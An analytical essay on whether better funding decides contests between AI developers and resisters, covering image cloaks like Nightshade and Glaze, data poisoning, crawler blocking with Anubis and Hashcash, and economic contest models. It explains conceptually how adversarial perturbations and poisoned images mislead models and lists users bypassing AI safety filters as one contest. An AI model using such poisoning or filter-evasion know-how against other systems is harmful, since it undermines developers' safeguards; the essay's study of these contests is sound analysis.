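# Do resource asymmetries decide arms races between AI developers and those resisting them?

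## The contests, the two sides and the claim to be tested

Companies that build artificial intelligence models need enormous amounts of text and pictures, and they also want some control over what people do with the finished models. Artists, publishers, website owners and ordinary users object to some part of this, and some of them have responded with technical measures. The companies work around these measures, and the objectors revise them. A contest like this, in which each side keeps changing its methods in response to the other, is usually called an arms race.

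One such contest is over the use of artists' pictures to train AI models. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian artist who draws fantasy creatures, prefers to treat her pictures with a free program called Nightshade before she uploads them, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). The program adds a cloak, a small, nearly invisible change meant to stop a model from learning from the image. The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that cloaking a single image can take hours. Later, a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them, collects the picture along with millions of others. A developer, meaning a company or laboratory that builds and trains AI models, then trains an image generator on the collection. Its engineers may never notice the cloak, or they may have software that finds cloaked pictures and discards or cleans them. In that case, the toolmakers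 can revise their program. The team behind Glaze, a companion program from the same University of Chicago laboratory, released version 2.1 with changes to resist a new attack, according to Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

Many people who follow this contest expect the developer to win because it has more money. The general claim is that in an arms race between AI developers and the people resisting them, the better-funded side wins because it is better funded. Shawn Shan, the graduate student who led the work on Nightshade, described a "huge power asymmetry" between artists and big companies in an interview with Keegan (2023), *Meet Nightshade*, and said the companies have "tons of people" who could look for altered images. A blogger at werd.io, linking to the interview in a post also titled *Meet Nightshade*, thought it "an unwinnable arms race", since every tool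 would meet a countermeasure and every countermeasure another tool. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) come closest to a scholarly version of the claim in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study of how websites keep crawlers out, where they observe that few of the available measures are designed with a determined, resource-rich adversary in mind.

The claim is hard to test because a rich company often also has some other advantage, which may be what decides the contest. The order of moves may matter, because a side that must commit first and cannot revise its move later is exposed to an opponent who can wait. Cost per attempt may also matter, because a method that is cheap to discover may still be too expensive to use if the user pays again for every page, message or image. By contrast, a trick that somebody finds once and can then apply to every target is valuable even to a person with no budget.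 Many small parties can pool data, tools or costs and so act as one large one. If the contest takes place on a machine that one side owns, the owner has final control over what runs there. The sides may also differ in their tolerance for errors, so that one can use blunt methods the other cannot. Any of these advantages could belong to the poorer side.

### How developers collect data and train on it

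A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. For a text model, the training software has the model predict the next word in a passage, then shifts every parameter slightly to make the real word more likely. It repeats this over a very large amount of text.

Image generators that work from written prompts learn from captioned pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. A feature extractor, Φ, condenses a picture x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), that captures its content and style. Another component, G, turns the caption s into a similar list, G(s), and training adjusts G until G(s) lies close to Φ(x). When a user types a prompt, G turns it into a list, and a decoder turns that list into a new picture. If many of the training captions contain an artist's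 name, the name alone can produce something like that artist's style. The training collections are huge and lightly checked. LAION, a public dataset behind several image models, covers 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its collectors mostly removed only pictures whose captions were very short or did not match.

Training a model from scratch is expensive. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) cites 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular openly available image generator. Developers therefore often take an existing model and continue training it on newly collected data. Fine-tuning does this on a small scale, with a narrow set of examples chosen for a purpose. The Glaze paper, by Shan and colleagues, reports that as few as 20 works by one artist are enough to make a general model imitate that artist, and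 that fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on a low-end home graphics card. Whoever copies an artist's style may therefore be a well-funded company or somebody with a home computer, and Shan and colleagues designed Glaze with both in mind.

Crawlers supply most of the raw material. A crawler downloads each page on a list of addresses, adds the links it finds there to the list, and repeats. Liu and colleagues sort AI crawlers by purpose, and OpenAI runs one of each type: GPTBot gathers training data, ChatGPT-User fetches pages needed to answer a user's question to the chatbot, and OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for a search engine. Other developers take their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A site owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. To enforce these rules, the owner has to recognise the crawler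 and refuse to serve it. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), this has become harder because AI agents can now operate an ordinary web browser, and site owners struggle to tell them from people.

Developers run crawled pages through a sequence of filters before training. Software extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality, and drops near-duplicates. Much of the resistance is aimed at this part of the process. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe these filters in *Anti-AI in the Wild* and found that 55.8% of the anti-AI actions in Reddit communities devoted to the fight over AI target crawling or training data.

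### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

Most of the barriers in these contests depend on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, person or bot, AI-made or human-made, and harmful or harmless request. Typically the program scores each input and flags anything above a threshold the operator picks.

A false alarm, or false positive, is a legitimate message, visitor or text that the classifier flags. A miss, or false negative, is an unwanted one that it lets through. With a given classifier, the operator can reduce either error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a mail provider receives 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are spam. At a cautious threshold, the filter might catch 900 of the spam messages and flag 9 of the 9,000 genuine ones. At a stricter threshold, it might catch 990 and flag 180, so catching 90 more spam messages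 means flagging 171 more genuine ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical. A better classifier makes the trade-off less severe, and money can help to build one, but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

The rarity of the unwanted thing matters too. Let π be the share of inputs that are unwanted, h the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate inputs that it flags by mistake. Then the proportion of flags that are correct is

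πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

If a classifier has h = 90% and f = 1%, and half of all inputs are unwanted, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only one input in a hundred is unwanted, the figure falls to about 48%. The harm from wrong flags depends on who uses the classifier. A developer that throws away some good web pages loses little, while a teacher who wrongly accuses a student of cheating can seriously hurt that student.

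### Why a tiny change to an image can mislead a model

Classifiers and image generators share a weakness. For almost any picture x, there is a change δ so faint that x + δ looks identical to x but changes the model's output: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of the technique, attributes the weakness to training, which leads models to rely on faint statistical patterns that human vision discards. A decade of new model designs has not removed the problem.

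Simple arithmetic helps explain how tiny changes to a picture can change a model's output. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 786,432 numbers. The simplest possible model multiplies each number by a weight w and adds up the results. Shifting every value by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the total by ε × Σ|w|. No single pixel changes noticeably, but several hundred thousand shifts all push the total in the same direction and can carry it across a threshold. Real models are far more complicated, but the calculation that guides training (the gradient) also gives the most damaging direction for each pixel, and software can take small steps in that direction until the output flips.

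A style cloak uses the same method on the feature extractor. It moves Φ(x + δ) towards the features of another style, so that a model trained on the picture associates the artist's name with the wrong style. The artist normally has no access to the model that will train on the picture and has to compute the change on a publicly available one. This can still work because a change that fools one model often fools another trained separately, a property known as transfer. The change must also survive routine compression and resizing, as well as deliberate attempts to remove it.

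Both defenders and attackers can use the technique. Designers of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, put such changes into their images to confuse puzzle-solving software. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can use the same mathematics.

### Who blocks and who bypasses

Papers on these contests usually speak of attackers and defenders, but they differ on which side is which. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) calls the person who alters her own photos the attacker and the company that trains a facial recognition model on them the defender, though it notes that the company aims to breach the user's privacy. The Chicago researchers changed their usage between papers. In the Glaze paper, the "attack" is the copying of an artist's style. In the Nightshade paper, eight months later, the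 attacker is whoever plants the altered images, even though Shan and colleagues recommend the tool as a defence for content owners. The 2026 survey of protective uses calls the owner of the photo the protector and the operator of the unwanted system the adversary.

The words also imply that one side is in the right, but people disagree about which side is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepts that AI bots strain the servers of sites that may be unable to afford upgrades, but it opposes proposed web standards that would make it easier for sites to block lawful crawling automatically.

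"Blocker" and "bypasser" are more neutral terms. The blocker puts up a barrier, and the bypasser tries to get past it. A resister is a person or group trying to stop, limit or raise the cost of something a developer does, and can be either a blocker or a bypasser. The table lists nine contests. Four have long records (CAPTCHAs, spam filtering, ad blocking and watermark removal), and the other five are still ongoing. The money column gives the usual case.

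| Contest | Who blocks | Who bypasses | Side with more money | What the blocker wants | What the bypasser wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Websites and the firms that supply the puzzles | Operators of bots | Blocker | Human visitors only | Accounts, tickets or data in bulk |
| Spam filtering | Email providers | Spammers | Blocker | Usable inboxes | Messages in front of many readers |
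| Ad blocking | Users and the authors of blocking tools | Publishers and advertising companies | Bypasser | Pages without ads | Advertising income |
| Cloaks on photos and artworks | Artists and people who post photos | Developers and individual imitators | Bypasser | A face or style that models cannot copy | Usable training images |
| Watermark removal | Media companies, and developers that mark their models' output | People who strip the hidden signal | Blocker | A way to check a file's origin | A file that nobody can trace |
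| Crawler blocking | Website owners | Developers and other data collectors | Bypasser | Control over copying, and lower server bills | Pages for training, search and assistants |
| Data poisoning | Developers, who filter their training data | Resisters who plant misleading material | Blocker | Clean data | A model that misbehaves, or a developer that pays for licences |
| Detectors of AI-made text and images | Schools, publishers and online platforms | People who pass off AI output as their own | Varies | To know what a person made | Work that passes as human |
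| Safety filters on AI models | Developers | Users who want a blocked answer | Blocker | No harmful answers | The answer |

The developer's role varies across the table. With cloaks and crawlers, it is the bypasser, trying to get material that someone has fenced off. With safety filters, it is the blocker, and its own users are trying to get around the filters. Data poisoning could arguably go either way, since an artist may think of a poisoned picture as a fence. The table treats the developer's data filters as the barrier because planted material has to get through them to affect the model. The richer side is the blocker in five rows and the bypasser in three. This helps test the claim, because if money decides these contests, it should do so in either role.

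Aims vary more than the entries on what each side wants show. Heather Zheng, who leads the Chicago laboratory with Ben Zhao, told a University of Chicago podcast in 2024 that the purpose of Nightshade is to make using unlicensed pictures more expensive than paying for them. Shan, in his interview with Keegan, counted a company's filtering out poisoned images as a partial success, because the company then does not train on them.

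Parties in the same row of the table also differ in wealth. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that a major news company can tell AI firms to pay or face a lawsuit, while a lone blogger or photographer cannot. The bypasser may also be poor. Cara, a platform where 1.5 million registered users share art, relies on volunteers and on money from its founder, the photographer Zhang Jingna. Its tags tell crawlers not to use its images for AI, but *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that it suffered three rounds of scraping, or bulk copying, in August 2026. The first scraper took more than 12 million images and left Zhang with a few thousand dollars in server fees. He was an individual who thought he was free to take the images, and he later apologised and took the data down. The second had never scraped a website before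 and used generative AI tools to do it.

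## What counts as a resource and what counts as winning

The man who first scraped Cara worked alone, but the platform's founder still got the bill. Whether money decided that contest depends on what counts as money and what counts as winning, and people use both words loosely.

### Budget, stake and effort

A side's budget is everything it could put into a contest, including cash, computing power, data, skilled staff and lawyers. A resource asymmetry is a lasting gap between two sides in any of these. A side's stake is what the prize is worth to it, and its effort is the part of its budget it actually uses.

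These amounts can be very different. A developer may have billions of dollars, but one more picture among 5 billion adds almost nothing to its model, so it has little reason to spend anything to get that picture. The artist who drew it may have a few hundred dollars in the bank, but her living may depend on her style.

The general claim that the better-funded side wins is about budgets, but economists who study contests have mostly written about other differences. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), for example, considers contestants who differ in motivation (how much they value the prize), strength (how much a little more effort achieves) and cunning (bargaining power). None of these is a budget, although a large budget can help to buy strength.

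### Four outcomes that people call winning

A blocker may stop the bypasser altogether, so that the developer never gets a usable picture or the user never gets the forbidden answer. It may instead make the bypass expensive, which is Nightshade's stated aim. It may also just delay the bypass. A publisher that earns most of an article's income in the first week gains a lot from a block that holds for a month. Finally, the blocker may lead the other side to bargain, as when a developer decides to pay for a licence.

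Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of economic research on fighting and theft, that weapons can serve as a bargaining tool even if nobody uses them. In *Bargaining versus Fighting*, Skaperdas (2006) applies the idea to lawsuits as well as arms, because what each side spends on enforcement changes what it would get if talks failed, and so changes the deal. A barrier that would eventually fall may therefore still be worth building if it improves the builder's terms in a settlement.

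### The standard contest model

The usual mathematical model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. Two sides put in efforts x and y, neither gets its effort back, and the first side wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The number m measures how strongly effort, rather than luck, decides the outcome. If the first side puts in twice as much effort as the second, it wins 59% of the time when m = 0.5, 67% when m = 1 and 89% when m = 3.

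Suppose m = 1, and the prize is worth V to the first side and W to the second. The first side's expected gain is Vx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize, which happens when

Vy / (x + y)² = 1.

The same reasoning for the second side gives

Wx / (x + y)² = 1.

The two left-hand sides are equal, so Vy = Wx and x/y = V/W. Each side's effort is therefore proportional to its stake, and by Tullock's formula the first side wins with probability V/(V + W). Solving for the efforts gives x = V²W/(V + W)² and y = VW²/(V + W)². These efforts are a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own effort.

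Neither side's budget appears in the answer, and the same is true in more general versions. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), which allows any number of players, the equilibrium depends on how much each player values the prize and what a unit of effort costs them. A budget matters only if it is too small to cover the effort a side would otherwise choose.

Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, tested this with 267 students. Groups of three competed for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds, and the model predicted a bid of 40 tokens each. Some groups had 90 tokens per player per round, others 180 and others 540. Average bids were 46, 70 and 46, so the budget affected bids, but the richest players bid no more than the poorest, probably because winning 180 tokens means less to someone who already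 has 540. In a further test, players with 180 tokens to bid and a separate fixed payment also bid less than those with 180 alone. However, all players in a session had the same budget, so the experiment did not pit rich against poor.

The model also helps explain why contests end in bargains. If a prize is worth $100 to each side, each spends $25 and wins half the time, for an expected gain of $25. Splitting the prize without a fight would give each $50. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that such a split is hard to sustain without an authority that enforces agreements. Developers and publishers can sign contracts and go to court, so they can make a deal more easily than the warring parties in the original models.

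### One picture, a million pictures

Suppose a picture is worth $0.10 to a company and $100 to the artist who made it. These figures are invented, but the gap is plausible. The company wins with probability 0.10/100.10, or about 0.1%. It spends a hundredth of a cent, and the artist spends about ten cents. Having a billion dollars in the bank would not change the result, because the picture is worth too little to the company to justify spending more.

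If one bypass works on a million pictures, the company's stake rises to $100,000, against $100 for each artist acting alone. The company then spends about $100 and wins 99.9% of the time, while the artist again spends ten cents. With equal stakes of $100, the artist would have spent $25. In *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, Nti (1999) found more generally that the weaker side in Tullock's game puts in less effort when the stronger side's stake goes up.

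By another measure of winning, the artist has done rather well, since she spent ten cents and cost the company about $100. But the company spreads that $100 over a million pictures, or a hundredth of a cent per picture.

If all the artists pool their money and act together, their joint stake is $100 million and the odds reverse. The best amount for them to spend jointly is about $99,800, or only ten cents each.

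| Contest | Company's stake | Artists' stake | Company spends | Artists spend | Company wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | $0.10 | $100 | $0.0001 | $0.10 | 0.1% |
| One bypass for a million pictures, against a lone artist | $100,000 | $100 | $99.80 | $0.10 | 99.9% |
| The same bypass, against all the artists as one | $100,000 | $100 million | $99.80 | $99,800 | 0.1% |
| The same pool with only $1,000 to spend | $100,000 | $100 million | $9,000 | $1,000 | 90% |

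In the last row, the budget does matter. The artists have by far the higher stake and would spend far more than $1,000 if they had it. The company's best response is to spend $9,000, and it wins nine times in ten. Volunteer projects may often be in this position, with many people who care a great deal but very little money.

Even if every artist can spare ten cents, free-riding may keep the pool from forming, because each artist benefits from it whether or not she pays. Suppose each artist decides separately how much to give to a common fund. She will add money only while an extra dollar in the fund raises her own expected prize by at least a dollar. Whether it does depends on the fund's total, regardless of who contributed, so she stops once the total reaches the ten cents she would have spent alone. A million artists deciding separately would therefore contribute ten cents between them.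 If all the others had already given their ten cents, the last artist's ten cents would raise her expected prize by about a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

A smaller group may be easier to organise. A thousand artists have a joint stake of $100,000, which is enough for even odds against the company, but each would have to pay $25. Developers don't have this problem, because a single company can decide to pay for a tool and use it on every picture it holds.

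### The paradox of power

Poorer sides often do better than their budgets suggest. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that they devote a larger part of their resources to the fight because they gain relatively little from productive work and relatively much from taking a share of what the other side produces.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over everything both produce. If both are equally good at producing, each puts m/(m + 1) times the average of their resources into fighting. With m = 1, a side with 60 units and a side with 140 would each put 50 into fighting. The first has 10 left for production and the second has 90, so they produce 100 units of goods and each expects to get half. The poorer side started with 30% of the resources and ends with 50% of the goods. Hirshleifer called this equal outcome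 the strong form of the paradox.

The outcome is equal only while the poorer side can match the richer one. With m = 1, it needs more than a third of the other's resources, and with m = 2, more than half. Below that point it uses everything it has and still falls short. With m = 1, a side with 10 units facing one with 190 would put in all 10, the richer side would put in about 35, and the poorer side would win 22% of the time. That is far more than its 5% share of the resources, and it fits Hirshleifer's weak form, in which the gap in outcomes is narrower than the gap in wealth. He concluded that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

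Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people, and Baik and colleagues count the results as support for the paradox of power. However, Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, built a model in which the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model fits AI developers only loosely, because its two sides fight over everything they both produce, whereas artists and website owners are not competing for a developer's whole income. Its reasoning about diverting people from other work probably does apply. In the model, if one side is four times as productive as the other in ordinary work, it puts half as much into the fight and wins only one time in three. Similarly, a company gives up a lot when it takes engineers off its main product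 to deal with a niche cloaking tool, while a graduate student who wants to publish a paper about that tool may work on it for a year.

### When a bypasser gives up

In Tullock's model, each side always spends something, however hopeless its position, but real bypassers often give up. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adapts a model from the Cold War to find the point at which they do.

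The bypasser makes y independent attempts. Each costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a single success earns the bypasser G. Its chance of getting through at least once is 1 − (1 − s)^y, and it chooses y to maximise its expected gain minus its total cost. The blocker moves first and can lower s by spending more. Once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), no attempt is worth making. When G is much larger than c, this threshold is roughly c/G, where the expected gain from one attempt equals its cost. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower s to the threshold the price of deterrence.

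In one example, getting in is worth as much to the bypasser as ten attempts cost, the blocker would lose the same amount, and an attempt on an unprotected system succeeds 75% of the time. Without any protection, the bypasser makes about two attempts and gets in 93% of the time. If the blocker spends the cost of about two attempts on protection, the bypasser makes nearly four attempts, but its chance of getting in falls to 63%. If the blocker spends the cost of about seven attempts, the bypasser stops trying. Stopping the bypasser completely is the blocker's cheapest option here, counting both spending and expected losses. With other values, the blocker may do better to protect the system only partly or not at all, and a small change in the system's initial weakness can switch its best choice from one of these options to another.

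For the pictures, the threshold depends heavily on reuse. A company will not pay $1 for an attempt on a picture worth ten cents, however weak the cloak. If reuse makes success worth $100,000, the company will give up only if the cloak defeats all but about one in 100,000 attempts.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the blocker knows what the prize is worth to the bypasser and what an attempt costs, and that attempts are independent, so a bypasser learns nothing from failure. Software engineers usually learn from failed attempts, which would make deterrence more expensive than the formula predicts. Some people also break protections for fun or prestige, so a calculation based on money may not predict when they will stop.

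### When a barrier rewards the bypasser's effort

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, considers what happens when the bypasser can weaken the barrier itself. In this model of cybersecurity, the blocker invests d in AI tools and the bypasser invests a. The chance that the bypasser gets through is

q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)].

Here q₀ is its chance before either side invests, and s measures how much useful information the blocker has. The function h(a) rises with the bypasser's investment because better tools make every attempt stronger. The function δ(a) falls, because the bypasser also learns how to defeat the tools that the blocker has deployed. This second effect, the adversarial discount, disappears if there is no barrier (d = 0).

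The blocker's spending can therefore make the bypasser's spending more productive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bypasser starts with a 50% chance of success, s = 1, h(a) starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 per unit the bypasser invests, and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a). If the blocker has invested nothing, the bypasser's first spending raises its chance at a rate of 12.5 percentage points per unit. The rate is 22 points if the blocker has invested one unit, but falls to 11 if it has invested ten, because the barrier is then so strong that weakening it a little does not help much. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, moderate protection can draw more effort from the bypasser than either no protection or a great deal. Protection still helps the blocker, because before the bypasser invests anything, one unit lowers the bypasser's chance from 50% to 33%, and ten units lower it to 8%. But if the discount is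 steep enough, the bypasser never backs off, and both sides keep spending heavily.

Bono also finds that when the model has a single equilibrium, the two sides reach it wherever they start. A blocker that invests late suffers more breaches on the way but reaches the same long-run position, so in that model a head start bought with money would not last.

A blocker is also at a disadvantage when it has many places to protect. If it must divide a fixed capacity to examine warning signs among 100 places, it starts 100 times worse off than if it had only one to protect. The number of places stops mattering if a warning sign at one place improves detection equally at all of them. Even if it helps the other places only a tenth as much, the disadvantage falls from a hundredfold to about ninefold. When separate organisations hold the warning signs, however, each one that shares them gets only part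 of the benefit, so Bono expects them to share too little. This is the free-riding problem that the artists face, although Bono applies it to these organisations by analogy and does not derive it from the model.

### Whether a dollar buys the same effort on both sides

Tullock's formula assumes that the two sides' resources, x and y, are equally effective, as Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. An hour of an artist's time and an hour on a thousand graphics processors are clearly not equally effective. Bono avoids the problem by measuring investment as intensity of use instead of dollars, but this leaves open how much intensity a given budget buys.

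*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies contestants who face different costs for the same effort. In the simplest contest of this kind, with m = 1 and equal stakes, the two sides spend the same amount of money, but a side that gets four times as much effort per dollar wins 80% of the time. Wealth can therefore matter in a second way, because a company that has already paid for its computers and staff may get far more out of its next dollar than an artist does. For the company to have even odds of winning the single picture worth ten cents, its dollar would have to be a thousand times as effective as the artist's.

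The result also depends on the formula. In Tullock's version, each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of their efforts. Hirshleifer compares this with a version that uses the difference, in which the side with the lower stake may give up entirely. In his example, with stakes of 400 and 100, the side with the higher stake spends about 66, the other spends nothing, and the higher-stake side wins 93% of the time. Tullock's formula with m = 1 gives that side an 80% chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any of these formulas in 2006, so the percentages are best read as showing which factors matter and in which direction.

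The models also treat the value of the prize as fixed, although fighting over a picture or a dataset may damage it. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies contests in which the greater effort always wins and effort changes the value of the prize. It shows that a side that has higher costs and values the prize less can sometimes get the larger payoff.

### Who moves first

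Tullock's and Bono's models have both sides choose at the same time, but in most contests over AI, one side acts and the other responds. If the artist moves first in Tullock's model with m = 1, she can protect the single picture completely by spending ten cents, since the company would then lose money by competing for it. Against a company with a $100,000 stake, she would spend two and a half cents and win 0.05% of the time, half as often as when both sides choose at the same time.

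Going first halves her chance of winning because she spends less on a contest she will almost certainly lose, and the savings leave her slightly better off overall. But the calculation assumes that the company learns only how much she spent. A developer that has downloaded a cloaked picture has the cloak itself, and can try one removal method after another on it.

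## Charging for each attempt: CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work

A website's owner controls access to its pages and can impose a toll on each attempt to reach them, but an artist cannot do this for a picture that a developer has already downloaded. A toll is a small burden that a blocker attaches to every visit or message, usually in a form other than money. Proof-of-work schemes require computing time, and CAPTCHAs require a few seconds of a person's attention.

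### When a toll works

A toll has to cost the bypasser more than one attempt is worth and cost a legitimate user less than that user will put up with. Suppose a visit is worth B to the operator of a bot, and P is the most a person will bear to make the same visit. The website sets a task of W units of work, and each unit costs the bot b and the person p. The toll works if

Wb > B and Wp < P.

Some value of W satisfies both only if

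p/b < P/B.

If the same work is 100 times as burdensome for a person as for a bot, requiring enough work to stop the bots will also drive away people, unless they value the visit more than 100 times as much as the bot's operator does.

As in Tullock's model, the bypasser's budget does not appear in this condition, since a rich spammer has no more reason than a poor one to send messages at a loss. The budget starts to matter when the toll is lower than the value of an attempt, because it then limits how many profitable attempts the bypasser can make. At a tenth of a cent per image, the man who first scraped Cara would have owed about $12,000, which might well have stopped him but which a large developer would hardly notice. At a ten-thousandth of a cent, he would have owed $12, which almost anybody could pay, so the budget would again not have mattered.

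### Hashcash and spam

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that email senders should have to do a small computation for each message. Adam Back independently invented the best-known scheme of this kind, Hashcash, and first proposed it in 1997. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes it as a way to throttle abuse of free services such as email.

Hashcash uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a fixed-length, random-looking string. Changing one character of the input changes the whole output, and nobody knows how to work backwards from an output to an input that produces it. To get an output that starts with several zeros, a computer has to keep trying inputs.

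The sender's program writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and a counter, and hashes it. The program keeps changing the counter and hashing again until the hash starts with enough zeros, then attaches the line to the message. The recipient's program hashes the line and checks that the zeros are there, that the address and time are right, and that nobody has used the line before. Each hexadecimal digit of the hash has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero, so a sender who must produce four leading zeros needs 65,536 attempts on average, while the recipient computes only one hash. Because the line contains the recipient's address, a spammer has to start again for every recipient.

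Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam.

1. A scheme that requires rebuilding the email system should reduce spam to about 1% of legitimate mail. They admit that the figure is arbitrary, but the best filters of the time already achieved 6%.
2. The average computer sends about 60 legitimate messages a day, leaving out mailing lists, which they exempt from the toll.
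3. A spammer's computer costs at most $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection. A spammer with 100 of them who wants to earn $100 a day needs another $1 from each.
4. Advertisers paid about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once paid 0.1 cents and might do so again if spam became scarce. At 0.1 cents, a computer brings in its $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. To hold it to that number, the puzzle must take 43 seconds.
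5. Spammers will buy fast computers, while other people will use the ones they have. The best puzzles available still left a fourfold gap between fast and slow machines, so a slow computer could send only about 500 messages a day, roughly eight times the average.
6. Spammers can also hijack other people's computers. If they control a million, reaching the 1% goal means holding each to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle of 346 seconds. That is only about four times what the average computer sends.

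Email use varies so much that even a limit of four or eight times the average would hold back some customers. Laurie and Clayton checked one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A limit of four times the average would have held back 1.56% of them, and a limit of eight times 0.62%. Measured by the hour, the figures rose to 13% and 5%, because many people turn on their computers shortly before they send mail and so have little time to solve puzzles, while a spammer's machine can solve them all day.

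The fourth premise is the most doubtful, since nobody knew how high the price of spam would go. At 0.005 cents per message, a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough, and few legitimate senders would have noticed it. But the hijacking argument does not depend on the price. A spammer who steals computing power pays almost nothing for each puzzle, so the only limit is the number of hours in a day. Spammers therefore did not need to be richer than email providers to get past the puzzles.

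Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, answered that the recipient's system could require proof-of-work only for mail that looked like spam. That would spare most legitimate senders, but it depends on a spam classifier, and Laurie and Clayton had expected combinations of proof-of-work and classifiers to be complex and fragile.

### Anubis

The idea came back when AI crawlers began to overload small websites. According to *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026), a blog post by Pinggy, which sells networking tools, the developer Xe Iaso created Anubis in January 2025 after an Amazon crawler overwhelmed a server. Anubis is a free program that runs in front of a website and sends each new visitor's browser a puzzle like Hashcash's. The browser solves the puzzle by running JavaScript code that the site sends, then receives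 a cookie, a small token that it shows on later visits.

If a crawler had to solve a fresh puzzle with four leading zeros for every page, a billion pages would take about 65.5 trillion hashes. One processor core that computes a million hashes a second would need about 18,000 hours. At two cents per core-hour, the hashing would cost about $360.

Real crawlers can get through with much less computation. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, measured about two million hashes a second on a small cloud machine that Google offers free. By default the cookie lasted seven days, so a crawler needed only one solution per site per week. Ormandy used the program's 11,508 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites that use it, and calculated that the free machine could get a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

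Many crawlers cannot reuse a cookie for that long, because they keep changing their internet addresses and the cookie works from only one. At kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, an average scraper address makes three or four requests and never comes back, according to Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site and posts as Ryabitsev-Prime. Such a crawler has to solve a puzzle for every three or four pages, but a billion pages would still cost only about $100.

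The default difficulty depends on how a site has set up the program. Ormandy found a default of four zeros in the source code in August 2025, and Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, still calls four the common default. However, the release notes for Anubis (2025) describe new settings that grade visitors by suspicion, with two zeros for moderate suspicion and four for extreme. An ordinary browser gets ten points under the standard rules, according to Techaro, the program's developer, and ten points count as moderate suspicion. Sites without these settings use the older default of four zeros.

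The table uses Zakaria's assumed speeds of 50 million hashes a second for native code, which runs directly on the processor, and half a million for JavaScript in a browser.

| Leading zeros | Hashes needed on average | Crawler with native code | Person's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.005 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 21 milliseconds | 2.1 seconds |
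| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

The person's computer takes 100 times as long as the crawler's at every difficulty level, and phones can be slower still. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, semiquaver, reported that a puzzle with six zeros took about 180 seconds on an iPhone 17, and wrote a native program that could solve it on the same phone in a fraction of a second. Adding zeros multiplies the solving time for both sides by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them.

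People who run websites report that Anubis helps, although these sums suggest it should be useless. Pinggy cites GNOME, a free software project, where only about 3.2% of requests solved the puzzle. Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that Anubis stops about two-thirds of the 6 million requests kernel.org receives each day for pages showing individual code changes. In another post, Ryabitsev-Prime wrote that Anubis and some further analysis together weeded out about 45% of all requests to the site. The crawlers that get through keep 14 to 16 of kernel.org's 90 processor cores busy. If the blocked requests would have taken as much processing as the ones that get through, crawlers would be using around 45 cores without Anubis, so it may be saving the site about 30.

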